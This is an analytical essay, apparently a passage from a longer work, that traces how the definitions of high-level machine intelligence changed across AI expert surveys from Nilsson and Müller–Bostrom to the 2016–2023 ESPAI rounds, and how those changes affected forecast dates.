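| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
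| All | | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, and every other group's median is eight to ten years later. The AGI group was the most eager to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. Its members were also committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a range of 2040 to 2050, which is a better summary than the single year.

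Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed such surveys, considered the TOP100 sample the only one free of three common faults. Other samples consisted mostly of people who were not AI scientists, consisted mainly of HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or were not selected by any objective criterion. The TOP100 figures are more reliable in the paper and Bostrom's book, which agree, than in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which gives this group the dates of the combined sample, apparently by a copying error, and so puts its 50% year a decade too early.

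The medians also don't show the long tail of late dates. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median. Seven respondents instead clicked "never" for the 50% mark, and 28 did for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Counting them as later than every date could only have moved the medians later, and the effect would be largest at 90%, where they made up a sixth of the replies. Oddly, about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the first question, though only seven of all the respondents thought HLMI would never have an even chance of existing.

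Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the survey's medians put too little probability on HLMI arriving late, and that a 10% chance of it not existing by 2075, or even 2100, seemed too low.

A later question asked respondents to assume that HLMI existed and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, after that. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, although the TOP100 group gave only 50% for thirty years and the AGI group gave 90%. This question compares machines with the best human instead of a typical one, but it still covers only "most professions". Müller and Bostrom's paper takes its general definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book, which requires machines to be far ahead in virtually all domains of interest, so respondents gave odds for something narrower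 than superintelligence as the paper defines it.

Müller and Bostrom (2014, *Questionnaire*) opened a version of their questionnaire to the public in July 2014 and asked people to fill it in only once. They hoped to learn how popular opinion on these questions would change over time, and suggested that someone later repeat the exact questionnaire with experts.

### Nilsson's 80% and the missing citation

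Nilsson's 2005 employment test is the most obvious possible source of the 2012 definition. Both concern people's jobs, and Nilsson was just as vague about "most".

The survey paper doesn't cite Nilsson. It does cite an article by Adams and colleagues, who had adopted Nilsson's goal, so Müller and Bostrom could have come across his idea there. But they cite the article only where they mention AGI researchers. It was published in the spring of 2012, a few months before the date on the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom compiled their reference list after the survey was over, though, so the citation doesn't show whether either of them had read the article when they wrote the definition.

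Kruel's emails suggest another route. Apart from the word "roughly", he asked Nilsson and the others the same question that Sandberg and Bostrom had asked in 2011.

Nilsson replied that human intelligence has too many sides for a single question. He said AI was already ahead of people at chess, at many planning and scheduling problems and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that it probably translated better than many translators. He mentioned his employment test and reworded the question to ask when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He put the chance at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

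Nilsson had in effect rewritten Bostrom's question in terms of jobs, and Bostrom's next survey put it in terms of professions. Nilsson's reply probably came early enough to influence the survey. He most likely wrote it early in 2012, and no earlier than October 2011, because it recommends an article from that month. When Kruel went on to ask about superhuman intelligence, Nilsson kept the employment test as his measure. Müller and Bostrom likewise kept "most professions" in their question about machines that surpass everyone.

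Bostrom knew of the exchange by 2014. In *Superintelligence* he sets Nilsson's three dates beside the survey results and considers them fairly representative of expert opinion. Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey, confirmed in her notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, that the figures come from Kruel's interviews. But Bostrom could have found the interview after writing the questionnaire, and in the main text of the chapter he doesn't say where the definition came from. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg also helped write the questionnaire, so the idea may not have been Müller's or Bostrom's. By the strict rule, the similarity between the employment test and the 2012 definition counts only as a resemblance, although a very close one.

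They also differ in ways that affect the date:

| | Nilsson in 2005 | Nilsson's reply to Kruel | Müller and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Tasks or jobs | Jobs | Professions |
| Coverage | "Most" tasks, or a growing fraction of jobs | About 80% | "Most" |
| Standard | Acceptable work | As well as humans or better | At least as well as a typical human |
| Cost clause | None | None | None |

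Bostrom introduces Nilsson's figures as "arrival dates for HLMI". He gives them an endnote but doesn't mention in the main text that Nilsson was dating a different event. If "most" means just over half, Nilsson's milestone is more demanding, and a forecaster should expect it later. His 50% year is ten years later than the survey's overall median but the same as the TOP100 group's. One person's forecast can't show how much covering more jobs affects the date.

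### Which professions, and how many of them

Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. Readers of Nilsson's reply to Kruel raised the same problem with 80% of jobs. One pointed out that if even a single person makes a living by flossing horses' teeth, that job counts as much as any other.

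The two ways of counting can give opposite answers. Suppose there are $N$ professions and profession $i$ employs $n_i$ people. Let $a_i$ be 1 if machines can do the profession well enough and 0 if they can't. The share of professions and the share of workers are then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad W = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}.$$

In an economy with 100 professions, the ten largest might employ 60% of all workers. If machines can do only those ten, $P$ is 10% and $W$ is 60%, so HLMI has arrived if we count workers but not if we count professions. If machines can do only the other ninety, $P$ is 90% and $W$ is 40%, and the results are reversed.

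$P$ also depends on how finely someone divides work into professions. One anonymous respondent observed that "researcher" could be one profession or hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher", and that each split makes the target harder to reach. Splitting a profession doesn't change $W$ as long as machines can do either all of its parts or none of them. But $W$ can fall even when machines get no worse, because as employers hand work to machines, fewer people remain in the automated professions and those professions count for less.

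Rolf Pfeifer, another respondent, didn't know what "most human professions" meant either, and expected the whole range of professions to have changed completely by the time HLMI arrived, if it ever did. The questionnaire didn't specify whether to consider the professions of 2012 or those of the year being forecast. The two could differ greatly, because people may well move into work that machines still can't do.

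Still, the loose "most" in Müller and Bostrom's definition has an advantage over a strict "all", because it allows exceptions. AI Impacts argued in 2014 that requiring machines to replace people in every economically useful skill sets too high a bar. Some customers may prefer a human waiter, for example, and it would matter little if machines never fully competed for that job. Müller and Bostrom could have kept this advantage by writing something like "at least 80% of workers' jobs", though the sentence would have been clumsier.

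### One machine or many, with or without a body

The anonymous respondent who asked about splitting professions also asked whether a system designed for just one profession counts, or whether the machine must be able to learn a profession as people do. If special-purpose systems counted, the respondent was not entirely sure that the target still lay in the future. In 2012, mathematicians and accountants already left much of their work to software.

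J. Mark Bishop, a critic of strong claims for AI who also commented on a draft of the paper, said he was forced to answer "never". He could accept that machines might match people in several separate, tightly specified professional fields. But he thought a single system covering most professions at once would need a kind of overall understanding that he couldn't imagine a machine achieving by following an algorithm. Depending on how respondents read the definition, they could therefore conclude that HLMI might already exist or that it never would.

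The questionnaire's wording supports Bishop's reading, since it defines HLMI as "one that can carry out" most professions, which suggests a single machine. Another anonymous respondent pointed out that this machine could still be a bundle of special-purpose programs, and concluded that HLMI might be much easier to build than an AGI. Such a bundle could also pass the employment test without being an AGI.

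Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition presupposes android robots. He wrote that a program without a body could plausibly be a run-of-the-mill accountant, doctor or lawyer, but obviously not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras, an engineer, supposed that physical work was included. Many respondents may have had mental work in mind, since only 4% chose robotics when asked which research approaches might contribute most. This evidence is weak, however, because over a third chose "embodied systems", and some respondents may have expected roofers' work to be automated eventually without regarding robotics as the main obstacle.

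### Who is a typical human?

One expert wrote back to Müller and Bostrom that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is. They persuaded the expert to answer anyway, but they don't report having settled what the term means.

A typical human can't do most professions at all, so the definition, taken literally, compares a machine surgeon with someone who has no surgical training. That would be a very low standard. The words "carry out" count against this reading, since a person who fails at an operation has not really carried out the profession of surgeon. Bowden's "run-of-the-mill" doctor fits the sensible reading, which compares the machine with a typical member of each profession. Most respondents probably read the definition this way, but nobody checked.

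Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that the questions seemed to assume people working without any technological help. An accountant uses a spreadsheet, and may in the future also use a very capable AI system. If the machine must match an accountant who has the best available software, the standard rises with every improvement in AI. Comparing the machine with an accountant who has only a pencil would keep the standard fixed, but nobody works that way anymore. The questionnaire also did not specify which tools the human worker could use.

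### The people who didn't answer

The definition was designed to avoid resistance but still met plenty of it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since before *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference but refused to take part in the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Changing "human-level" to "high-level" could not satisfy him, because he objected to asking the question at all.

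Tom Ziemke did respond, but he complained on the PT-AI page that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. Doubters could click "never" when they gave dates, but they had to assume that HLMI would exist for the next two questions, about superintelligence and the effects on humanity. Ziemke thought this would make the answers very hard to interpret. His complaint applies much less to the headline dates than to those two questions.

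Müller and Bostrom had anticipated people like Dreyfus. Their invitation asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Afterwards they randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100, and emailed them personally to urge them to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the concern that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small to judge this confidently.

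Some people probably had more ordinary reasons than Dreyfus for not replying. For instance, the PT-AI list included about 15 participants in a workshop on the web and philosophy, several of whom didn't answer. But 379 of the 549 people on the lists did not reply. With more than half of the opinions missing, the median for the whole group could in principle be almost any year, or "never".

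## How the 2016 definitions, "every task" and "any occupation", were written

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with three colleagues, ran the next major survey, of machine learning researchers, in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that they consulted all previous surveys of AI experts and based their definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's from 2012. Müller and Bostrom hadn't named a source for theirs. Grace and her colleagues kept the label but changed almost everything else in the definition.

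Most respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a smaller group answered one about full automation of labor (FAOL). The table gives both wordings, from AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI).

| Clause | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | "unaided machines" | "unaided machines" |
| How much they can do | "every task" | "all occupations" |
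| How well, and at what price | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same words |
| What to leave out | "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", for example "being accepted as a jury member" | The same, with "occupations" instead of "tasks" |
| Possible or in use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same words |

The designers defined full automation of labor (FAOL) in two steps. They first defined when a single occupation is "fully automatable", using all the clauses in the table, and then defined FAOL as the point when all occupations are. When they restated the condition, they added that the machines need not exist yet, as long as they "could be built to carry out the task" in any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

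The main text of the 2016 survey's paper gives only the first sentence of the HLMI definition that respondents saw, leaving out the jury member example and the instruction about feasibility. The abstract shortens the definition further, to AI "outperforming humans in all tasks", which also omits the condition that machines do the tasks more cheaply.

### What the designers kept from 2012

Much of the material around the 2016 definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey. Respondents to both surveys were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Half of the 2016 HLMI group answered questions in the same fixed-probabilities framing as in 2012. Both surveys also used a behavioral criterion.

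The designers also kept the follow-up question about superintelligence, but changed "most professions" to "all professions". The new version described machines vastly better than humans, which the designers explained as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. HLMI would therefore meet this description without becoming more skilled if its running costs fell drastically after it arrived. The designers kept the word "professions" in this question, although they had removed it from the definition of HLMI.

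### From a "typical human" to "human workers"

AI Impacts' *Some survey results* gives one reason for rewriting the definition, the fear that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. In a podcast interview, *#40* by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Grace said that the designers had interviewed some AI researchers before the survey, and one suspected that people were reading "human level" as the level of a basic human without any particular skills. Someone who read it that way could expect human-level AI in 20 years and an AI that can do AI research in 60 without contradiction, because most humans can't do AI research.

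This reading is natural with the 2012 phrase "typical human" but much less so with "human workers", because the obvious comparison for a machine surgeon is then a human surgeon.

The new phrase, "better than human workers", doesn't specify which workers, though. It could mean better than the median paid worker or better than all of them. In the same interview, Grace remembered the question as requiring machines to do every task at least as well as the best human at it, but she said she had forgotten some of the details, and the questionnaire doesn't mention the best human.

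The designers specified the human comparison more carefully in the questionnaire's narrow tasks than in the main definition, which refers only to "human workers". The tasks included folding laundry as well and as fast as "the median human clothing store employee", matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and translating about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.

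The designers checked how people understood the questions, which Müller and Bostrom aren't known to have done. They tested the questions on one person at a time, asking after each answer what the person thought the question meant. Some people had completely misunderstood, for example by not noticing that the question about superintelligence was about something beyond human level. The designers rewrote and retested the questions over several rounds. Grace estimated that the definition took about half a day's thought. She also remarked that people don't read questions very carefully. The questionnaire's estimated median completion time was 12 minutes.

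### "Unaided machines"

The 2012 definition didn't rule out human help. An AI system that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct might have counted as carrying out part of the profession, and a generous respondent could have counted it as carrying out the whole profession. The word "unaided" in the 2016 definition excludes this kind of help. It presumably doesn't exclude machines that need repairs, because repair is also a task, and machines that could do every task would do the repairs too.

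The word doesn't resolve Richard Sutton's objection to the 2012 questionnaire, because the 2016 wording still doesn't specify which tools the human workers may use. The designers don't give a source for the word in any of their accounts.

The plural "machines" is also new. The 2012 definition described "one that can carry out" most professions, which led J. Mark Bishop to answer "never". Grace recalled that the designers had considered whether a single machine must do everything or whether different machines could do different tasks. The HLMI wording fits the second reading better but doesn't quite rule out the first. The restated FAOL wording is clearer. It requires only that someone could build machines for any given occupation, so separate special-purpose machines could satisfy it, as they could Nilsson's employment test.

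### "Every task"

Changing "most" to "every" removed the need to choose between counting professions and counting workers, because the share is 100% either way when machines can do everything.

It also made the milestone much harder to reach. AI Impacts helped write a definition that comes close to requiring full coverage, but its web page on the meaning of "human-level AI" warns that full coverage is "too high a bar", using the example of the human waiter. AI Impacts first published the page in January 2014 and revised it as late as August 2022, so the warning could be later than the survey.

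The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the 2016 definition tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage. That instruction resolves the waiter example, but not the case of an obscure skill that machines happen to lack, such as repairing a rare kind of church organ. Such a gap would keep the 2016 definition from being met indefinitely while having almost no effect on the economy. The designers said they feared that people had imagined too low a level of performance. This was a good reason to change what machines are compared with, but a weaker reason to require every task, and they could have combined "human workers" with "95% of tasks".

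"Task" is also ambiguous. In the first week's notes for her online reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), Grace had asked whether a human-level AI must match people at everything they can be paid for, everything they are good for, or only mental tasks, and whether those included daydreaming. The 2016 wording doesn't mention physical work, but a literal reader should include it because nothing excludes it. Unpaid work is less clear, because "every task" seems to include it and "human workers" seems not to. Filan (2021), discussing the survey with Grace in the podcast episode *10*, described the difference between its two questions as one between tasks people might do for money and all tasks.

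According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by someone who worked at AI Impacts during its next two surveys, Grace meant "task" very generally, so that any occupation is one complicated task. The FAOL wording supports this, since "the task" that machines carry out there is an occupation. But a respondent could easily think of a task as something short and well specified, like writing an email. One reader of the essay instead argued that "all tasks" must include every managerial, political and strategic decision, so automating them all would amount to an AI takeover.

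In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace wrote that "the '-er' is all-important" when she warned readers not to confuse the narrow task of "math research" with the occupation "math researcher", which machines should take over later.

### Where the cost clause came from

Neither the 2012 definition nor the earlier polls on human-level AI required machines to be cheaper than people. Grace had raised the question of cost before the survey, in the reading-group notes of September 2014. She called it "one big ambiguity" whether human-level AI means a machine that does tasks as well as a human at any price, or one that does them at the price of a human.

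She returned to the point in February 2015 in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015). She argued that expensive human-level AI could plausibly arrive years before an affordable version and should matter much less to the economy, but that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate concepts for them. She asked whether the two should have different names, and wrote that AI Impacts had made a disambiguation page for the time being.

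That page, on "human-level AI", explains which meaning suits which question. Human level at the price of a human is the relevant standard for asking when AI will replace workers, when the economy will grow very fast, or when legitimate AI development might build up into an intelligence explosion. Human level at any cost matters more for asking how people will react to such a machine and whether it might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction.

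The designers of the 2016 survey chose the economic meaning by adding a cost clause. They wrote that AI would have profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people. This choice is less suitable for someone worried about a single dangerous system, which could exist long before it was cheap. For example, a government might be willing to run an AI that costs a hundred times a strategist's salary, but that AI would not meet the 2016 definition.

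The title of Grace's 2015 post closely resembles the definition, although the definition's "better and more cheaply" is slightly stricter than the title's "at least human-level at human cost". There is no record that the clause came from the post. But the two texts appeared fifteen months apart, Grace was a lead designer of the survey, and she brought up price again in 2018 when she described how the designers had worked on the definition. These facts are much better evidence of a link than similar wording alone.

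In October 2015, Muehlhauser (2015) tried to make the 2012 definition precise for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*. He defined HLMI as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do each one, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost. He suggested changing the numbers to suit the question. Someone interested in the job market might ask about 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as computer security and negotiation, and ignore cost.

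Muehlhauser's definition specifies coverage, the comparator and training time more precisely than the 2016 one. The 2016 survey's designers may well have known his definition, since he drew heavily on AI Impacts' work and Open Philanthropy helped support the survey, but there is no sign that they borrowed from it.

The distance between his cost limit and theirs could amount to decades. The 2016 questionnaire told some respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years. If a machine's cost consisted entirely of hardware and kept falling at that rate, a machine that starts at $k$ times a worker's cost would match the worker's cost after

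$$t = 10\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln 20}\ \text{years}.$$

For $k = 10{,}000$ this is about 31 years, for $k = 10$ about 8, and for $k = 2$ a little over 2. These figures only illustrate the scale, since better software could shorten the delay and slower hardware progress could lengthen it. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. But it added that an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person, and concluded that the delay is hard to estimate.

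The 2016 definition requires machines to work "better and more cheaply" than people. AI Impacts imagined an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. That AI would not meet the definition, so machines could replace everyone in this way without human-level AI having arrived. The definition is therefore an imperfect guide to unemployment, even though it includes cost for economic reasons.

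If competition from machines lowers wages, the condition "more cheaply than human workers" becomes harder to meet, and machines could stop meeting it without becoming more expensive.

### The jury member

An AI that weighs evidence better than any juror still can't sit on a jury, because courts require human jurors. If the 2016 definition had said "every task" without an exception for such cases, jury service alone could have led respondents to answer "never". The 2012 definition didn't need an exception, because "most professions" already allowed for a few that machines would never enter.

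The clause excludes *aspects* of tasks rather than whole tasks. Respondents set aside only the value people place on having a human do the task, so weighing evidence and carrying plates without dropping them still count.

The advantage of being human is often hard to separate from skill. A nurse comforts patients partly by knowing what to say, which a machine might learn, and partly by being another person. Respondents have to decide how much of the job remains without the second part, and the questionnaire's only example is the juror. Sport is even harder to judge, since a tennis-playing robot with a perfect serve might not draw a crowd.

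The clause has no documented source. The closest earlier idea is AI Impacts' waiter example, if it was on the page by then. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper on the work left for humans once AI can do all economically useful tasks more productively, draws a similar distinction. It describes "preference limits", where people like a process that isn't automated, and "moral limits", where they think a human must exercise judgment. The waiter is an example of the first and the juror of the second. Both limits are reasons to expect that people will still have paid work after HLMI arrives, and the 2016 definition deliberately sets them aside.

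### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

The 2016 instruction tells respondents to disregard how long employers would take to buy the machine. The 2012 definition was also about ability, since it described what a machine "can" do, but it didn't tell respondents to ignore that delay. The 2016 instruction resembles the feasibility wording that Gordon and Helmer tried in 1964 and Nilsson's later explanation that his test concerned the capability to automate jobs, but the designers credit neither.

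The definitions are less clear about what counts as feasible. Respondents to the HLMI question estimate the probability of HLMI "existing", which suggests that somebody has built it. The FAOL wording requires only that machines "could be built". A respondent who expects laboratories to wait ten years before building something they know how to build could therefore reasonably date HLMI ten years later than FAOL.

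The questionnaire defines "feasible" in terms of what a leading laboratory could do within a year, but only for the narrow tasks. Those come in the fifth of the seven parts and the HLMI question comes in the first, so respondents had not yet seen the definition when they estimated a date for HLMI. In her 2018 interview, Grace described automating an occupation as something that would be possible "without spending too much time and effort", but the occupation questions include no such limit.

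The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the cost clause, because the price of a machine depends on how many people buy it. A robot nurse built by hand in a laboratory might cost more than a whole ward's staff, while a mass-produced one might cost less than a single nurse. To decide whether machines could do the work "more cheaply", a respondent has to assume some level of production, and large-scale production is a form of adoption. AI Impacts had asked on its page whether human-level AI must be available in a particular quantity or price range, but the survey didn't specify this.

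### Where the occupation question came from

The AI researcher who thought people were reading "human level" too modestly also suggested asking about occupations. He correctly predicted that the answers would be very different. Respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI. Grace recalled this with some admiration in 2018 but didn't name him.

FAOL is the strictest form of employment criterion. It looks derived from Nilsson's employment test, extended from a fraction of jobs to all of them. Grace knew of Nilsson's forecast, since she mentions it in her notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, but the only documented origin of the question is the unnamed researcher's suggestion. It is unknown whether he had Nilsson in mind.

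The designers intended FAOL as another way to ask about something like human-level AI, not as a separate milestone. They used several approaches to reduce the effect of any one way of asking. They asked about HLMI directly, asked about occupations, and asked researchers how far their own field had come so that they could extrapolate. Their paper calls the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI one, with more emphasis on the consequences for employment.

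The 2016 questions about occupations partly settled whether respondents should think of today's jobs or future ones, which had been unclear in 2012. Rolf Pfeifer had expected all the professions to change before HLMI arrived. The 2016 questionnaire asks about four "present-day occupations" (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then asks respondents to name an existing occupation that will be among the last to become automatable. Respondents were probably thinking of today's jobs by the time they reached FAOL, although the FAOL sentence says only "all occupations".

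If every occupation is a task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, but not necessarily the reverse. In that case, HLMI can't arrive before FAOL, as AI Impacts pointed out. The argument depends on the general meaning of "task" that Grace intended. A respondent who thought of tasks as small, separate pieces of work would have no reason to accept it.

### The same label for a stricter milestone

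Anything that meets the 2016 definition should also meet the 2012 one, unless the 2012 definition requires a single machine, but AI could meet the 2012 definition and still fall well short of the 2016 one. In their paper's appendix, the 2016 survey's designers call their definition "more demanding" and note that, other things being equal, surveys with less demanding definitions should predict earlier dates. AI Impacts suggested the change of definition as one reason why the 2016 survey produced later dates than earlier surveys.

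Yet they kept the name "high-level machine intelligence". They had a good reason, since Grace told Filan that the HLMI question was the closest of theirs to what previous surveys had asked. But the shared name made the two definitions easy to confuse, even for the people who knew them best. In the main text of the same paper, they compare their results with those in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* and describe its HLMI question as "almost identical". That survey had used the 2012 wording, which referred to a typical human and didn't mention cost. They conclude that the similar dates make their findings more robust. But the 2016 milestone is harder to reach, so if respondents had read both definitions closely, similar dates would have been a sign that the surveys disagreed.

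Müller and Bostrom chose the label "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid the term "human-level", but the 2016 paper says its definition was meant to capture the widely discussed ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI".

### One case under four definitions

Suppose an economy has 1,000 job titles and 100 million workers. Machines can do 850 of the jobs as well as a typical worker in each, but they cost twice the worker's wage. Those 850 jobs employ 70 million people.

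Nilsson's reply to Kruel set the mark at around 80% of human jobs. The machines pass if jobs are counted by title (85%) but fail if they are counted by person employed (70%). They meet the 2012 definition either way, because both figures are clearly "most" and that definition ignores price. They fail both 2016 definitions on coverage, quality and cost.

The table shows what happens as the machines improve, assuming that separate machines may share the work and that "typical human" means a typical member of the profession.

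| What machines can do | Nilsson's 80%, counting titles | Nilsson's 80%, counting workers | 2012 definition | FAOL | 2016 definition of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of titles and 70% of workers' jobs, equal quality, twice the wage | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The same jobs and quality, at the wage | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Every job, equal quality, at the wage | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
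| Every job, better than the best worker, at 90% of the wage | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met, if every task belongs to some job |

Halving the machines' cost from twice the human wage to the same wage might change the economy a great deal, but it doesn't change which definitions are met. At twice the wage, few employers would buy the machines except for night shifts or jobs they can't fill, while many would at least consider buying them at the same wage. The older definitions have no cost clause, so the price doesn't affect whether they are met. The 2016 definitions require machines to work "more cheaply" than people, and these machines only match the wage. Even a further cut wouldn't meet the 2016 definitions while the machines still can't do 150 jobs.

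Raising coverage to every job changes the result only for the version of Nilsson's test that counts workers. Both 2016 definitions are still unmet, because they require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and these machines only match people on quality and price. Only the last row satisfies FAOL. It also satisfies HLMI, unless "every task" includes tasks that nobody does for a living.

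The pattern is easier to see in symbols. For occupation $i$, let $q_i$ be the machine's performance divided by the worker's, and let $c_i$ be its cost divided by the worker's. Counting by job titles, the 2012 definition and FAOL require

$$\frac{\#\{i : q_i \ge 1\}}{N} > \frac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_i q_i > 1,\ \ \max_i c_i < 1$$

respectively. The first condition depends on the middle of the range of occupations, and the second on the single hardest occupation and the single most expensive one. Machines could do 999 of the 1,000 jobs superbly at a hundredth of the wage, and FAOL would still be waiting for the last one.

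## What changes when the same survey asks about tasks or about occupations

AI Impacts and its collaborators have published three rounds of the survey, from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In each round, they randomly gave some respondents the HLMI question, about every task, and others the FAOL question, about all occupations. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views about AI, so a large difference between their answers must come mostly from the questions. The table gives the results from the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published in October 2025. The dates are the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 10% or 50% chance.

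| Round | Respondents | HLMI answers | FAOL answers | HLMI 10% | HLMI 50% | FAOL 10% | FAOL 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 97 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 202 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 774 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Some of these dates differ slightly elsewhere. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, before small changes to its code. The text of the journal paper gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2136, but the 2138 in the table matches the forecast of 122 years in the original paper on the 2016 survey.

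The gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Although the gap was smaller in 2023 than in 2016, it was larger in proportion to the wait. Respondents in 2016 put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, while those in 2022 and 2023 put it nearly four times as far away.

The FAOL date has also varied more between surveys, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, partly because fewer people answered that question. The 2023 survey's expansion from two publication venues to six explains little of the 48-year shift. Respondents from the two original venues differed from the rest by about six years on FAOL and about three months on HLMI.

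### What each group saw first

People in the HLMI group went almost straight from the definition to their forecast. People in the FAOL group first made forecasts for the four named occupations, from truck driver to AI researcher, and for a "last" occupation, which they chose because it seemed especially hard to automate.

So the experiment compares two sets of questions, not just two definitions. The designers could have separated the effect of the definition from that of the earlier questions by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about the five jobs, and others about HLMI after asking about them. They did neither, and almost all the questions stayed the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

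### From three numbers per person to one date

Grace and colleagues discarded incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as a probability that fell over time. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In 2023 they counted "never" as 100 million years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rechecked these steps for the 2023 data. The gamma curve used by Grace and colleagues has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

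Averaging has a larger effect, especially on FAOL. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 50% in 2110, close to the published 2116, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The HLMI curve reaches 80% by 2110. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL group split into two large clusters, one giving probabilities near zero and the other near 100%, while the HLMI group did not. The FAOL date therefore falls between the views of two groups, and many respondents would have thought it far too early or far too late.

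The gap is just as clear in the raw answers, so it doesn't depend on any of this processing. The next table gives the median answers. The first row comes from people who were asked for a year given a probability, and the other rows from people who were asked for a probability given a year.

| | HLMI 2016 | FAOL 2016 | HLMI 2023 | FAOL 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
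| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% | Not asked | 10% |

In 2016 the two groups' median probabilities for the next 20 years differed by a factor of a thousand, as AI Impacts pointed out.

A few "never" answers can't explain the gap either. The *mean* wait for a 50% chance of FAOL in the 2023 survey was about 784,000 years, and each "never" counted as 100 million years, so fewer than 1% of the people who answered that question can have answered "never".

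### Why FAOL should come first

Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, as long as an occupation counts as a task. FAOL must therefore arrive either before HLMI or at the same moment. If $F(t)$ is the chance that a milestone has arrived by year $t$, a consistent forecaster must have

$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) \ge F_{\text{HLMI}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The combined forecasts break this rule badly. By 2047 the HLMI forecast has reached 50%, while the FAOL forecast is still below 20%.

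No respondent necessarily broke the rule, since nobody dated both milestones. Slate Star Codex, a blog by Scott Alexander, remarked of the 2016 results that the experts contradicted each other and often themselves. On this question, the data support only the claim that they contradicted each other, because two groups that should have agreed on average did not.

The argument works only if combining tasks is itself a task. A nurse takes blood pressure, gives injections, calms relatives and decides which of these to do first. If "task" means only the separate activities, machines might do each one better than any nurse and still be unable to work a shift, because deciding what to do and switching between activities weren't counted as tasks. On the broader reading, a task is anything human workers do, so "every task" includes deciding what to do next.

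The cost clause is a second reason the HLMI and FAOL standards can give different results. Suppose a job has ten parts, and a person does each for \$10, for a total of \$100. Ten specialized machines do the parts for \$9 each, but each of the nine handovers between machines costs \$2. The machines are cheaper at every part, but the whole job costs \$108. If handovers don't count as tasks, these machines meet the HLMI standard on price but fail the FAOL standard.

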